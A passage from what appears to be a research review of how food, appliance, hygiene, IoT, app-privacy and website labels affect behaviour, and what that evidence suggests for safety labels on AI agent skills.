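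Two of the labels gave an overall judgment. Nutri-Score graded each product from A to E, and SENS used four coloured symbols with advice on how often to eat the product. The other two showed energy, fat, sugars and salt separately. Nutri-Couleurs coloured each one red, amber or green, and Nutri-Repère used plain blue bars.

The researchers compared loyalty-card purchases in the last six weeks of the trial with those in the same weeks a year earlier, then subtracted the change in the control shops. They left out the first four weeks, when some products didn't have their labels yet and shoppers were still curious about the new stickers.

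Nutri-Score did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by about 14 percent, or one extra purchase per category for every 48 shoppers over six weeks. It had no detectable effect on purchases of the least healthy third. The nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by 2.5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This improvement had a Cohen's d of 0.02, a tenth of the value Cohen called small.

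It would be a serious failing if a safety label had no effect on whether people chose the worst products. Buying a healthier bread as well as the usual groceries slightly improves a shopper's diet on average, but installing an extra safe skill does not protect a user from a malicious one.

Most of Nutri-Score's effect came from fresh prepared foods, the category in which nutritional quality varied most. The breads were fairly similar, so switching between them couldn't improve a basket much. With only four categories, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it makes sense that a label helps more when products differ and a better one is available.

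### The gap between laboratory and shop

Dubois and colleagues compared their results with a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues (2020), which tested the same four labels. Participants chose food for their households from a catalogue of 290 products, first without labels and then with them, and had to buy some of what they chose. Both studies scored the food with a British nutrient formula that runs from −15 (best) to 40 (worst).

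| Label | Shoppers who noticed labels in the shop | Ranked three products correctly, before and during the trial | Change in basket score, shops | Change in basket score, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56%, then 89% | −0.142 | −2.65 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | 61%, then 28% | −0.115 | −1.40 |
| SENS | 46% | 65%, then 79% | −0.062 | −0.81 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61%, then 21% | −0.024 | −1.02 |

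On average, the laboratory effects were 17 times as large as the shop effects. That ratio is rough, because none of the four shop effects was clearly different from zero. But even if Nutri-Score's shop effect were at the favourable end of its plausible range, an improvement of about 0.31 points, the laboratory effect would be more than eight times as large.

Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The laboratory participants had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, so the labels stood out. Every product had a label, whereas manufacturers in the shop trial could decline to take part. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, and they made only two sets of choices, so they had little time to return to their usual habits.

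Browser experiments erred in the opposite direction, making people look more careless than they were in everyday use. Both results may occur because participants do what they think the researchers want, such as finishing the task in a banking experiment or using labels that have just appeared in a shopping experiment.

The laboratory results predicted which label would work best more accurately than how large its effect would be. Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both studies, although the other two labels swapped places. A laboratory test may therefore help a designer choose between labels, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much the chosen label will help. An earlier simulation used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating that simulation with the much smaller effects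 they found.

Comprehension was also a poor guide to purchases. Interviewers asked shoppers to rank three products by nutritional quality, using the information on the back of the pack before the trial and the new labels during it. Nutri-Couleurs made people much worse at this, yet it ranked second for its effect on purchases. The test favoured Nutri-Score, whose grades come from a version of the formula that determined the right answers. Someone who used Nutri-Couleurs to avoid salt could have chosen sensibly and still been marked wrong.

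The gap is sometimes narrower than 17 to 1. Dubois and colleagues cite an analysis by Long and colleagues (2015), which found that calorie labels on menus cut 18 calories per meal in laboratory and online studies and 8 in restaurants. The restaurant result could have been due to chance. Researchers have no standard ratio for estimating real-world effects from laboratory results.

In a more recent review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) concluded that calorie labels lead people to select and buy slightly fewer calories. The review's publisher, Cochrane, reports in *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* that the average reduction across 25 studies was 1.8 percent, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. According to the summary *Can calorie (energy) labelling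 change people's selection and consumption of food*, the evidence runs only to August 2021 and includes too few studies of alcohol for a confident estimate.

Policy analysts treat laboratory evidence with caution. Nesta's *Enforce front of pack labelling FOPL* (2025) used only the real-world studies of packaged food from the Cochrane review in its model of front-of-pack labelling.

An effect of 1.8 percent can be worthwhile for food, because people eat several times a day and small differences add up over years. But a malicious skill can do all its damage in one afternoon, and nearly all malicious installs would still happen if a label prevented only 1.8 percent of them.

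### Chile's warnings: shoppers and recipes

In 2016, Chile began requiring warnings on packaged foods whose concentration of sugar or calories exceeded a threshold. The law applied to all producers, so a missing warning meant that the product was below the threshold. In the French trial, a missing label might have meant only that the manufacturer had declined to take part.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied how the law affected breakfast cereals. Shoppers switched from cereals with warnings to cereals without them, and most of this switching involved products they had wrongly believed to be healthy. They would have learned little from a warning on an obviously sugary cereal.

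Producers responded as well. Many changed their recipes, and products clustered at the thresholds, as theory predicts.

An invented example separates the effect of shoppers' choices from the effect of producers' recipe changes. A household eats 600 grams of a cereal that is 24 percent sugar and 400 grams of one that is 12 percent sugar, which together contain 192 grams of sugar. If a warning label leads the household to replace 100 grams of the sweeter cereal with the other one, the total falls to 180 grams, a reduction of 6 percent. If the producer instead cuts the sweeter cereal to 19 percent sugar to avoid the warning, and the household buys the same amounts, the total falls to 162 grams, a reduction of 16 percent. The recipe change also benefits people who never look at labels.

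The effects of shoppers switching products and producers changing recipes can't simply be added together, because shoppers have less reason to leave a cereal that loses its warning after a recipe change. Barahona and colleagues therefore modeled the whole market, including shoppers' beliefs and producers' choices of price and recipe. They estimated that the warnings were worth 1.8 percent of total spending to consumers, and that producers' responses increased the benefit. The switching and the new recipes appear in the data, but the estimated benefit depends on the model's assumptions about what shoppers believed and wanted.

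Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle studied many kinds of food in *Food Labeling Policies* and found that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9 percent and their calorie intake by 6 percent. Shoppers mostly switched to other products of the same kind, especially when the labels told them something new. The clustering of products at the label thresholds varied widely between kinds of food, probably because some recipes are cheaper to change than others.

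These reductions are much larger than the improvement in France, but they don't show that warnings work better than grades. Chile's warnings were compulsory nationwide, so researchers couldn't compare randomly chosen groups of shops with and without them. The French trial lasted only ten weeks, so it could measure how shoppers responded to the labels but would miss most of the recipe changes producers might make in response.

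### Energy marks and grades

Refrigerators in the United States have a compulsory label with detailed information about energy costs, and efficient models can also display the ENERGY STAR seal. In *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, Houde (2014) used sales data to infer how buyers responded to each. Some were willing to pay far more for the seal than the energy savings were worth. Others responded to electricity costs but ignored the seal, and a third group responded to neither. Houde estimated that buyers' imperfect information cost them between $12 and $17 per refrigerator.

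In the published version, Houde (2018) concluded that the mark may help some buyers pay attention to energy use but may discourage others from working through the more accurate cost figures. This is evidence from a real market that a simple label can replace closer checking, although Houde inferred these groups of buyers from purchases and didn't observe what anyone read. On a skill listing, the closest equivalent to the cost figures is the skill's instructions. A user who skips them because of a badge may lose much more than the few dollars the mistake costs a refrigerator buyer.

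When buyers value the mark itself, manufacturers also have a reason to build refrigerators that only just qualify for it. Chilean food producers faced the same incentive at the warning thresholds.

A tiered label rewards improvement at more than one level, but its grades can go out of date. As European appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the original A. Eventually most new models were in the top classes, and a shopper could mistake A+ for an excellent grade when it was one of the lowest on sale. In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It made the criteria strict enough that almost no models earned an A, to leave room for better ones, so a refrigerator could drop several grades without using any more electricity.

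An AI safety grade can also become too favorable over time. A product that earned an A last year may be more dangerous now if attackers have since learned to get around the safeguards the test checked. A grade should therefore include the test's date and version.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows, two months after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display their grades, and most soon required it.

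Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, where restaurants had to display their hygiene grades. This estimate accounts for changes in the scoring rules, one of which alone had added about 8 points. Customers also responded to the grades. A restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score before grades were introduced, but compulsory grades raised revenue by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and lowered it by about 1 percent for those with a C.

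But scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a restaurant could lose its A over a single point. Jin and Leslie tested this with hospital records and found that the grades reduced admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent, which suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner.

The result was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grading afterwards. In 61 percent of the policy debates they identified, people cited the illness finding. The researchers had relied on the finding themselves when planning a randomised trial in Seattle, and re-examined it only after noticing how erratic the hospital figures were.

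Jin and Leslie's method builds on a simple comparison:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (comparison area after − comparison area before)

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, assuming that, without the grades, illness would have changed by the same proportion in both places. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964, and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the original study began. Its main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Northern California didn't have the outbreak, so it was a poor comparison for Los Angeles.

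Cases had been falling across Southern California since the outbreak peaked in 1994 and 1995. In 1998, when Los Angeles introduced the grades, reported salmonella fell by 20 percent there and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other Southern California counties as if they had also introduced grades in 1998, they estimated an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

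Jin and Leslie also compared admissions for foodborne illness with admissions for other digestive disorders. They wrongly assumed in their model that the two followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where foodborne admissions fell and the others rose. Ho and colleagues corrected this, used the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, and found no effect. Foodborne admissions had fallen by about 17 percent both there and in Los Angeles.

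In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to California as a whole, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argue that this is unlikely because the benefits would have had to spread across ten counties within the first few months, before inspectors could have graded most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. Such a spread would also undermine the original study, which relied on comparing neighbouring areas. The outbreak better explains the decline because it accounts for both its timing and its geography.

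The re-analysis doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on illness. In the corrected comparison for 1995 to 1999, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero, but the plausible range ran from a fall of about 18 percent in foodborne admissions to a rise of about 22 percent. These admissions are too rare and too dependent on outbreaks for a more precise estimate.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, so the evidence that customers preferred restaurants with an A still stands. The rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the illness finding was Jin and Leslie's main evidence that inspectors hadn't just started grading more leniently.

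Studies of other cities are mixed. In New York, *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found better compliance with food-safety rules but no clear gain in sales. Food Safety News's *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that linked the city's grades to fewer salmonella cases. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found no discernible reduction in illness there, but New York had introduced grades only in 2010, so Ho had less time to observe one. Any comparison of illness before and after grading can also mislead, as in the original Los Angeles study, if an outbreak happens to end around when grading begins.

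Showing customers hygiene scores while they are choosing a restaurant may help. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a project that posted San Francisco's scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 percent relative to those with higher scores. When the researchers added an alert for only the worst restaurants, intentions fell by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

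### Inflated and inconsistent grades

Customers who respond to a grade benefit only if it reflects a restaurant's hygiene. Ho found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A. If 95 of 100 restaurants have an A and 10 of the 100 are dirty, at least 5 of the dirty ones must have an A. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from an A, though they can still avoid the few restaurants with lower grades.

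New York's grades varied more, but its inspections were inconsistent, and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Ho also found that grading shifted inspectors' time from more serious health hazards to disputes over grades. A labeling scheme can therefore do harm even if its labels mislead nobody, because it can divert resources from work that protects people.

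Familiarity between inspectors and restaurateurs may be one cause of grade inflation. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) analysed 336,208 inspections in Los Angeles and linked inflated grades to repeated contact between the two. Rotating inspectors might reduce the problem. An automated scanner has no such relationship with a skill's author, although the author can still game it.

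### Coverage, measurement and repeated choices

Chile's warnings had the advantage of being compulsory, which most labels on AI products are not. Where labels are voluntary, even good sellers may not use them. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that, under a voluntary grading system, the better A-grade restaurants often didn't display their grades. The study's explanation is that these restaurants wanted to show that they didn't need the grade, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out. A customer who avoided every restaurant that didn't display a grade would have missed some of the best.

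A directory of agent skills can make labels compulsory by scanning every skill before publishing it. A missing label would then be informative within the directory, but users can also get skills from a code repository or a colleague. If labeling burdens honest authors, some may publish where labels aren't required.

Sugar is also much easier to measure than safety. Two competent laboratories will find about the same amount in a cereal, and the cereal won't change after the shopper takes it home. A skill's behaviour can depend on what the user asks for, its author can update it after a scan, and a malicious author will try to hide the harmful part. Restaurant hygiene is a closer comparison because it changes between visits and its grades depend partly on an inspector's judgment. Those grades were much less reliable than a measurement of sugar.

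Some features of a skill are easier to measure, such as whether it includes scripts or requests access to private files. Labels based on these features could work like Chile's by giving honest authors a reason to remove access that their skills don't need. This would limit the damage if an attacker later took over a skill. It would do less against malicious authors, who could openly request little access and conceal the rest.

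Food labels helped more because people buy food often, which gave shoppers many chances to use the labels and meant that producers who kept a warning could lose sales every week. Someone who installs a few skills a year gets much less practice. Developers of free skills have no revenue to lose, so a bad grade would put pressure on them only if they cared about their downloads or reputation, or if the directory ranked their skills lower because of it.

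## Security labels, privacy labels and trust seals on digital products

Internet-connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT), phone apps and websites are closer to AI products than food is, because people often can't judge their security even after years of use. A hacked camera, for example, may keep recording normally. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) used a Dutch consumer association's laboratory results for 469 connected cameras, printers, speakers and watches, and found no evidence that customers gave better ratings to devices with better security and privacy. A label could therefore give buyers information that reviews don't, but buyers are unlikely to notice if the label is wrong.

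### Choosing between imaginary devices

The largest comparison of label formats for these devices is a hypothetical choice experiment reported in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,918 UK adults to one of seven labels. Participants made 20 choices about two kinds of device, such as a security camera and a smart TV. Each time, they could buy nothing or pick one of three versions that differed in price, features and whether they had the label.

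The odds ratios below show how much the label multiplied the odds of someone choosing a device. The third column converts them into the share of people who would choose the labelled device over an identical one without a label (odds ratio / [1 + odds ratio]).

| Label | Odds ratio | Would choose the labelled device | Average guess at the chance that it could be hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 | 85% | 49% |
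| Same facts without the icon | 5.21 | 84% | 51% |
| Grade A | 3.56 | 78% | 43% |
| Seal (Secured by Design) | 3.09 | 76% | 44% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% | 58% |
| Facts: short support, data shared | 2.09 | 68% | 55% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 46% | 63% |

Good features mattered more than any label. Premium functions, such as a higher-resolution camera, had an average odds ratio of 11.8.

Mediocre labels helped to sell devices, which is the most awkward result for label designers. People preferred a device graded D to one with no label. They even preferred a device whose label showed that it would soon stop getting updates and that it shared personal data to an unlabelled one. Only the G grade put people off, and that effect was clearly significant only for security cameras.

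Preferring a device labelled D to an unlabelled one can be reasonable if buyers suspect that the unlabelled one is worse. Unraveling requires this kind of suspicion, which players in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game often lacked. But participants may have found any official-looking mark reassuring. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each person saw only one label and never had to choose between an A and a D. In a shop with both, the D might put buyers off.

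Johnson and colleagues concluded that the labels didn't create a false sense of security, since participants thought even a device with an A had a 43 percent chance of being vulnerable to hacking. This is weak evidence because participants didn't rate an unlabelled device for comparison, and nobody knows the correct figure for these imaginary products. Participants who saw the A also tended to agree that such devices would protect them from online threats, averaging 5.2 out of 7. The experiment didn't measure whether owners of a labelled device would be slower to change its password.

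When participants saw all three formats at the end, 47 percent said the list of facts would be most helpful, 41 percent chose the grades and 13 percent the seal. Using labels may change that preference. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 people who at first expected dense labels to help them more. After these people compared products, their preferences shifted towards designs that took less mental effort.

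### Which facts change people's minds

A label has room for only a few of the facts about a product. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tested 33 possible label statements on 1,371 online workers in the United States. Each participant imagined buying a smart speaker or light bulb and saw three labels, one at a time, each with one statement and a plain explanation.

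The table shows the factor by which some of these statements changed the odds of a participant reporting more risk or more willingness to buy, compared with a label saying only that the device used data for its own functions.

| Statement on the label | Odds of reporting more risk | Odds of being more willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Data sold to third parties | × 26.6 | ÷ 24.1 |
| No access control, such as a password | × 19.1 | ÷ 16.3 |
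| No security updates | × 9.6 | ÷ 8.4 |
| Data shared with nobody | ÷ 50.9 | × 18.5 |
| Login requires a second proof of identity | ÷ 45.6 | × 8.3 |
| Internal and external security audits | ÷ 2.7 | × 1.6 |
| Security flaws fixed within a month on average | × 3.1 | ÷ 3.0 |

The last statement backfired. The researchers had expected it to reassure people, because an industry guideline gives makers a month to fix the most severe flaws. Someone who doesn't know the guideline may find a month alarming. Safety labels that include a number should also include something to compare it with, or users will make their own comparisons.

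Audits had the weakest positive effect in the study, although an audit is the closest item on the list to an independent safety check. Participants were also less confident that they understood the statements about audits, and 22 percent got a simple question about the positive statement wrong even though the label had just explained it. People reacted much more strongly to statements with an obvious personal consequence, such as the sale of their data.

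Perceived risk and willingness to buy usually moved in opposite directions, but not by the same amount. A second login step made a device seem much safer but did not increase willingness to buy as much, partly because extra steps are a nuisance. Many people also owned devices that concerned them. Of those asked about smart speakers, 93 percent were at least slightly concerned about the data the speakers collect, yet 54 percent had one at home.

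### Why imaginary payments are too high

Researchers can turn hypothetical choices into a price by comparing the effect of the label with the effect of cost:

willingness to pay = label coefficient / size of the price coefficient

The coefficients are the logarithms of the odds ratios. Suppose a label multiplies the odds of a purchase by 3.5 and each extra pound multiplies them by 0.95. The coefficients are then 1.25 and −0.051, and the label is worth 1.25 / 0.051, or about £24, because a price rise of that size would cancel its effect.

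Johnson and colleagues used this method to estimate that people would pay an extra £42 for a £100 security camera with the most effective label. The largest price difference in the experiment was £40, so the estimate relies on the pattern continuing slightly beyond the prices participants saw.

The estimate is also probably too high for purchases in a shop. Participants who pick the £140 camera don't actually spend the extra £40, so they can make a good impression by choosing the safer product without paying for it. The survey also presents the label as one of three differences between products, whereas a real box also carries recycling marks, safety marks and advertising. Johnson and colleagues warned participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay, which may have reduced the overstatement. Emami-Naeini and colleagues also expected their results to exaggerate the effects,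 because they showed each statement alone, whereas a full label would show several together.

An "incentive-compatible" study tries to solve the first problem by giving participants a financial reason to answer truthfully. In one common design, they name the most they would pay, a computer draws a random price, and they must buy if the price is below their limit, so overstating can cost them money. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues ran an incentive-compatible study with 180 people. Vetrivel and colleagues cite it as confirmation that people will pay more for security and privacy when they have the relevant information. This makes it less likely that the hypothetical results only reflect politeness. It doesn't remove the second problem, since participants are still shown the information.

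Vetrivel and colleagues analyzed sales records from a large Dutch online shop from January 2019 to August 2023. After they adjusted for price and other factors, devices that scored 1.5 points higher for security and privacy, on a scale of 1 to 10, sold 56 percent more. A similar improvement in a device's overall test rating was associated with only 17 percent more sales. The link between security and sales was weaker at higher prices.

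The 56 percent more likely reflects some companies being good at both security and selling than the effect of a label, although the records can't confirm this. The ratings came from an association whose members make up about 5 percent of Dutch households, so most buyers had probably never seen them.

The Dutch government required the shops to display one security fact, how long a device would receive updates. Devices with complete information sold 69 percent more than others, but this may be because shops take more care over the pages of their bestsellers. Compliance was poor, and only 28 percent of product links had complete information on at least one of two stores. Devices with complete information on both stores had better expert ratings for updates, so buyers could learn something about the maker from the disclosure, even if it didn't cause the extra sales.

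### Singapore's four levels

Singapore has put a tiered security label on internet-connected devices since 2020. *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, says the scheme aims to help consumers identify better-protected products and to give manufacturers a reason to make them. Level 1 covers basics such as unique default passwords, software updates and a process for handling reported flaws. Level 2 adds requirements, which for routers will include encrypted connections, secure storage and stronger login checks. Manufacturers declare that their products meet Levels 1 and 2, while Levels 3 and 4 also require tests by an independent laboratory.

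A shopper may not realise that two-star and three-star products differ in who checked them as well as in how strict the check was. If a declaration turns out to be false, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore can ask the maker to fix the product, or it can review or remove the label.

Manufacturers choose which level to apply for, and at first some levels attracted no applicants. The Atlantic Council (2022) found no products at Level 3 and suggested that Singapore could simplify the scheme if that continued. Under agreements with Finland and Germany, Singapore treats the Finnish label as equivalent to Level 3 and the German label as equivalent to Level 2, so manufacturers can avoid repeating tests. A traveller who saw the Finnish and German labels side by side couldn't tell that only one of them required laboratory tests.

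By mid-February 2026, 870 products had received a label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). The agency's public list of current products had 516 entries that month. Labels last up to three years and the agency archives expired ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

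These figures measure how many manufacturers take part, not how the labels affect shoppers. Cybersecurity Magazine reports that Singapore judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, whether products move to higher levels, and surveys of public awareness. The scheme could do well on all three measures without changing what people buy. Its official pages give no sales figures by level and no comparison of purchases before and after it began.

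Singapore requires every home router sold there to meet Level 1, and the government plans to raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027 because the existing rules don't stop more sophisticated attacks. In 2025, a global operation found that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers. Since no router below Level 1 is on sale, the Level 1 label can't help shoppers choose. The requirement still protects people who never look at the label, as well as third parties, because attackers use infected routers against other people's systems.

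### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States chose a voluntary seal, but no products carry it yet. Under the Federal Communications Commission's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), qualifying devices will carry the US Cyber Trust Mark and a QR code that links to a public registry with more detail.

The programme has struggled to start. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces its history from its announcement in July 2023. UL Solutions, which was to lead work on standards and testing, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about its ties to China. In April 2026, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body, to replace it (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*).

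On October 27, 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how to run the programme, including the design of the label. It has not settled the security requirements, the tests or the registry. The commissioner in charge, Olivia Trusty, wants labelled products on sale in 2027, so no sales or behaviour data can exist before then.

The FCC is considering whether to make manufacturers renew a product's Cyber Trust Mark certification every three years (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). It is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home cameras and products for children. Comments are due by December 23.

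Companies have reasons to stay out even if their devices are secure. Wiley warns that a company using the mark makes a public claim about security, and the FCC has declined to shield participants from lawsuits if a device is later hacked. Some secure products may therefore lack the mark. In Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini recommends compulsory labels because companies with something to hide could also opt out of a voluntary scheme.

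### Permission lists and privacy labels on phones

Phone users have had information about apps' access to their data for much longer. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before every installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested this system with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In each, only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the survey, 3 percent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

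The agreement between the two methods makes the attention figure more convincing, though 25 people is a small sample. The list had two of the weaknesses that later appeared in approval prompts for AI agents. It came up every time, even for harmless apps, and it described technical access instead of consequences. In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, which gives users some context for the request.

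In December 2020, Apple began requiring developers to fill in a privacy label for each app. The label groups the data an app collects by whether the developer uses it to track people or links it to their identity. Apple doesn't check each declaration before publishing it.

Audits soon found errors in privacy labels. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) recorded the data that 1,687 apps sent from a phone and compared it with the apps' labels. At least 276 apps, or 16 percent, sent undeclared data. The true share is probably higher, because an automated test misses anything an app sends only after someone logs in or uses it for a while.

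The most reassuring label, "Data Not Collected", was unreliable too. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined apps whose developers declared that they collected no data. Some 80 percent contained at least one software library associated with tracking, and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company's servers when first opened. These figures aren't rates of false labels, because a library can sit unused and contacting a server doesn't prove that the developer broke Apple's rules. Both figures were lower than for apps that declared data collection, so the label was somewhat informative, but the apps' behavior was still far from what a user would take the label to mean.

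Some of these errors may be unintentional, because many developers build apps with other companies' code and may not know all the data it sends. People who reuse someone else's script in an agent skill have the same difficulty, so their self-declared labels can also be wrong by mistake.

Accurate labels would also have to be clear. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 non-expert iPhone users. Participants misread the labels' structure, struggled with unfamiliar terms and found no connection between the labels and the phone's privacy settings. Interviews with so few people can't show how common each problem is.

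Download data suggests that the labels had some effect anyway. Bian, Ma and Tang (2021), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared each app's iPhone version with its Android version, which had no such label at the time. After an app's label appeared, its weekly iPhone downloads fell by an average of 14 percent relative to Android. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps with close substitutes, as we would expect if people were reading the labels.

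The comparison accounts for anything that changed an app's popularity on both systems, such as bad publicity, but not for changes that affected only iPhones. Apple was restricting tracking by advertisers in the same period, which made it harder for developers to find new users, so some of the 14 percent may not be due to the labels. If the labels did cause the rest, that is a mixed success, because people were responding to declarations that were often wrong. A developer who honestly declared everything could lose downloads to one who declared nothing.

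### A seal that pointed the wrong way

Edelman's study of website seals, discussed earlier for its theory of adverse selection, measured this kind of error directly. Edelman took a list of popular sites from an internet provider's traffic records and checked which had the TRUSTe seal, which was the best-known seal for websites' privacy practices. To judge the sites independently, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose automated tests downloaded programs to look for unwanted software and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam followed.

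By that standard, 5.4 percent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so harmless hobby pages that had no reason to seek a seal don't fully explain it.

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were safe, but someone choosing between two similar sites would have done better to pick the one without it. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies, were slightly more likely than others to be trustworthy. The Bureau investigated the business behind a site before certifying it, while TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves.

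TRUSTe could have replied that it certified privacy policies, not freedom from spam or unwanted software. A site can accurately describe an unpleasant practice in its policy and then do what the policy says. That reply defends the seal on its own terms, but it doesn't make the seal more useful to visitors who took it as a general sign of safety, as many people did with the browser padlock.

TRUSTe's checks were also less thorough than it claimed. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with the company over its failure to carry out promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The Cyber Trust Mark's proposed renewals will protect buyers only if someone actually does the checks.

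### Harmful extensions with official badges

Browser extensions are the closest of these products to agent skills. They are small programs, often by unknown authors, that can read much of what a user does. Google's Chrome Web Store gives a "Featured" badge to extensions that its staff have reviewed and found to follow its technical guidelines and meet a high standard of design. A separate mark shows that the publisher has a verified identity and a good record.

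The security company Koi Security documented two cases of such marks appearing on harmful extensions in 2025. In July, it described a group of 18 Chrome and Edge extensions, with about 2.3 million users in total, that tracked the pages people visited and could redirect them elsewhere. One, a tool for picking colours from a web page, had more than 100,000 installs, a verified mark and featured placement. In December, the company reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a featured extension with more than 6 million Chrome users, had been copying people's conversations with AI chatbots.

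Koi Security sells protection against bad extensions, and it looked for striking examples. The cases show that a reviewed and popular extension can be harmful, but not how often this happens. Estimating whether featured extensions are safer than ordinary ones would require testing a random sample of each, as Edelman in effect did for websites.

In both cases the harmful code arrived in an update, so a more careful first review wouldn't have caught it. The colour picker had worked as advertised for years, and Urban VPN Proxy began collecting conversations in a version released in July 2025. Browsers install updates automatically, so people who had chosen a harmless extension with an accurate badge received a harmful one without making another decision.

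## Experiments on AI labels that measure trust and intentions

Researchers have mostly tested labels for AI products by inventing the products and asking people how much they trust them. This lets the researchers change only the label, but participants don't buy or use anything.

### Traffic lights for fridges and voice assistants

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had an AI-generated picture and the logo of a made-up brand. Three-quarters of the products also had a tiered label, a row of three circles with the red, yellow or green one filled in. Participants learned that the colour showed how far the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how this had been measured.

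Each person rated 16 products, half of which came with an advertising slogan. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose with the grade. In a separate task, participants compared two labels and estimated how much more they would pay for the product with the better one. Their estimates were highest for going from a red label to a green one.

Pfeuffer's main statistics are Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for an effect but not its size. Each one compares how well two models predict the data, one where the grade affects ratings and one where it doesn't. For trust, the factor was more than 10²³¹, which leaves no doubt that the grades mattered, but a designer would also want to know whether a green label adds half a point of trust or two points.

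The slogans had no effect, with or without a label. A product's grade also did not change what people later thought of its brand, but each brand had appeared only once. Pfeuffer suggests that people might need to see a brand with the same grade several times before the grade affects the brand's reputation.

Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. Pfeuffer considers this a bias, because people had no grounds for trusting these products even moderately, and argues that tiered labels should be compulsory. But red, yellow and green appeared equally often in the experiment, so yellow was a sensible guess for an unlabelled product.

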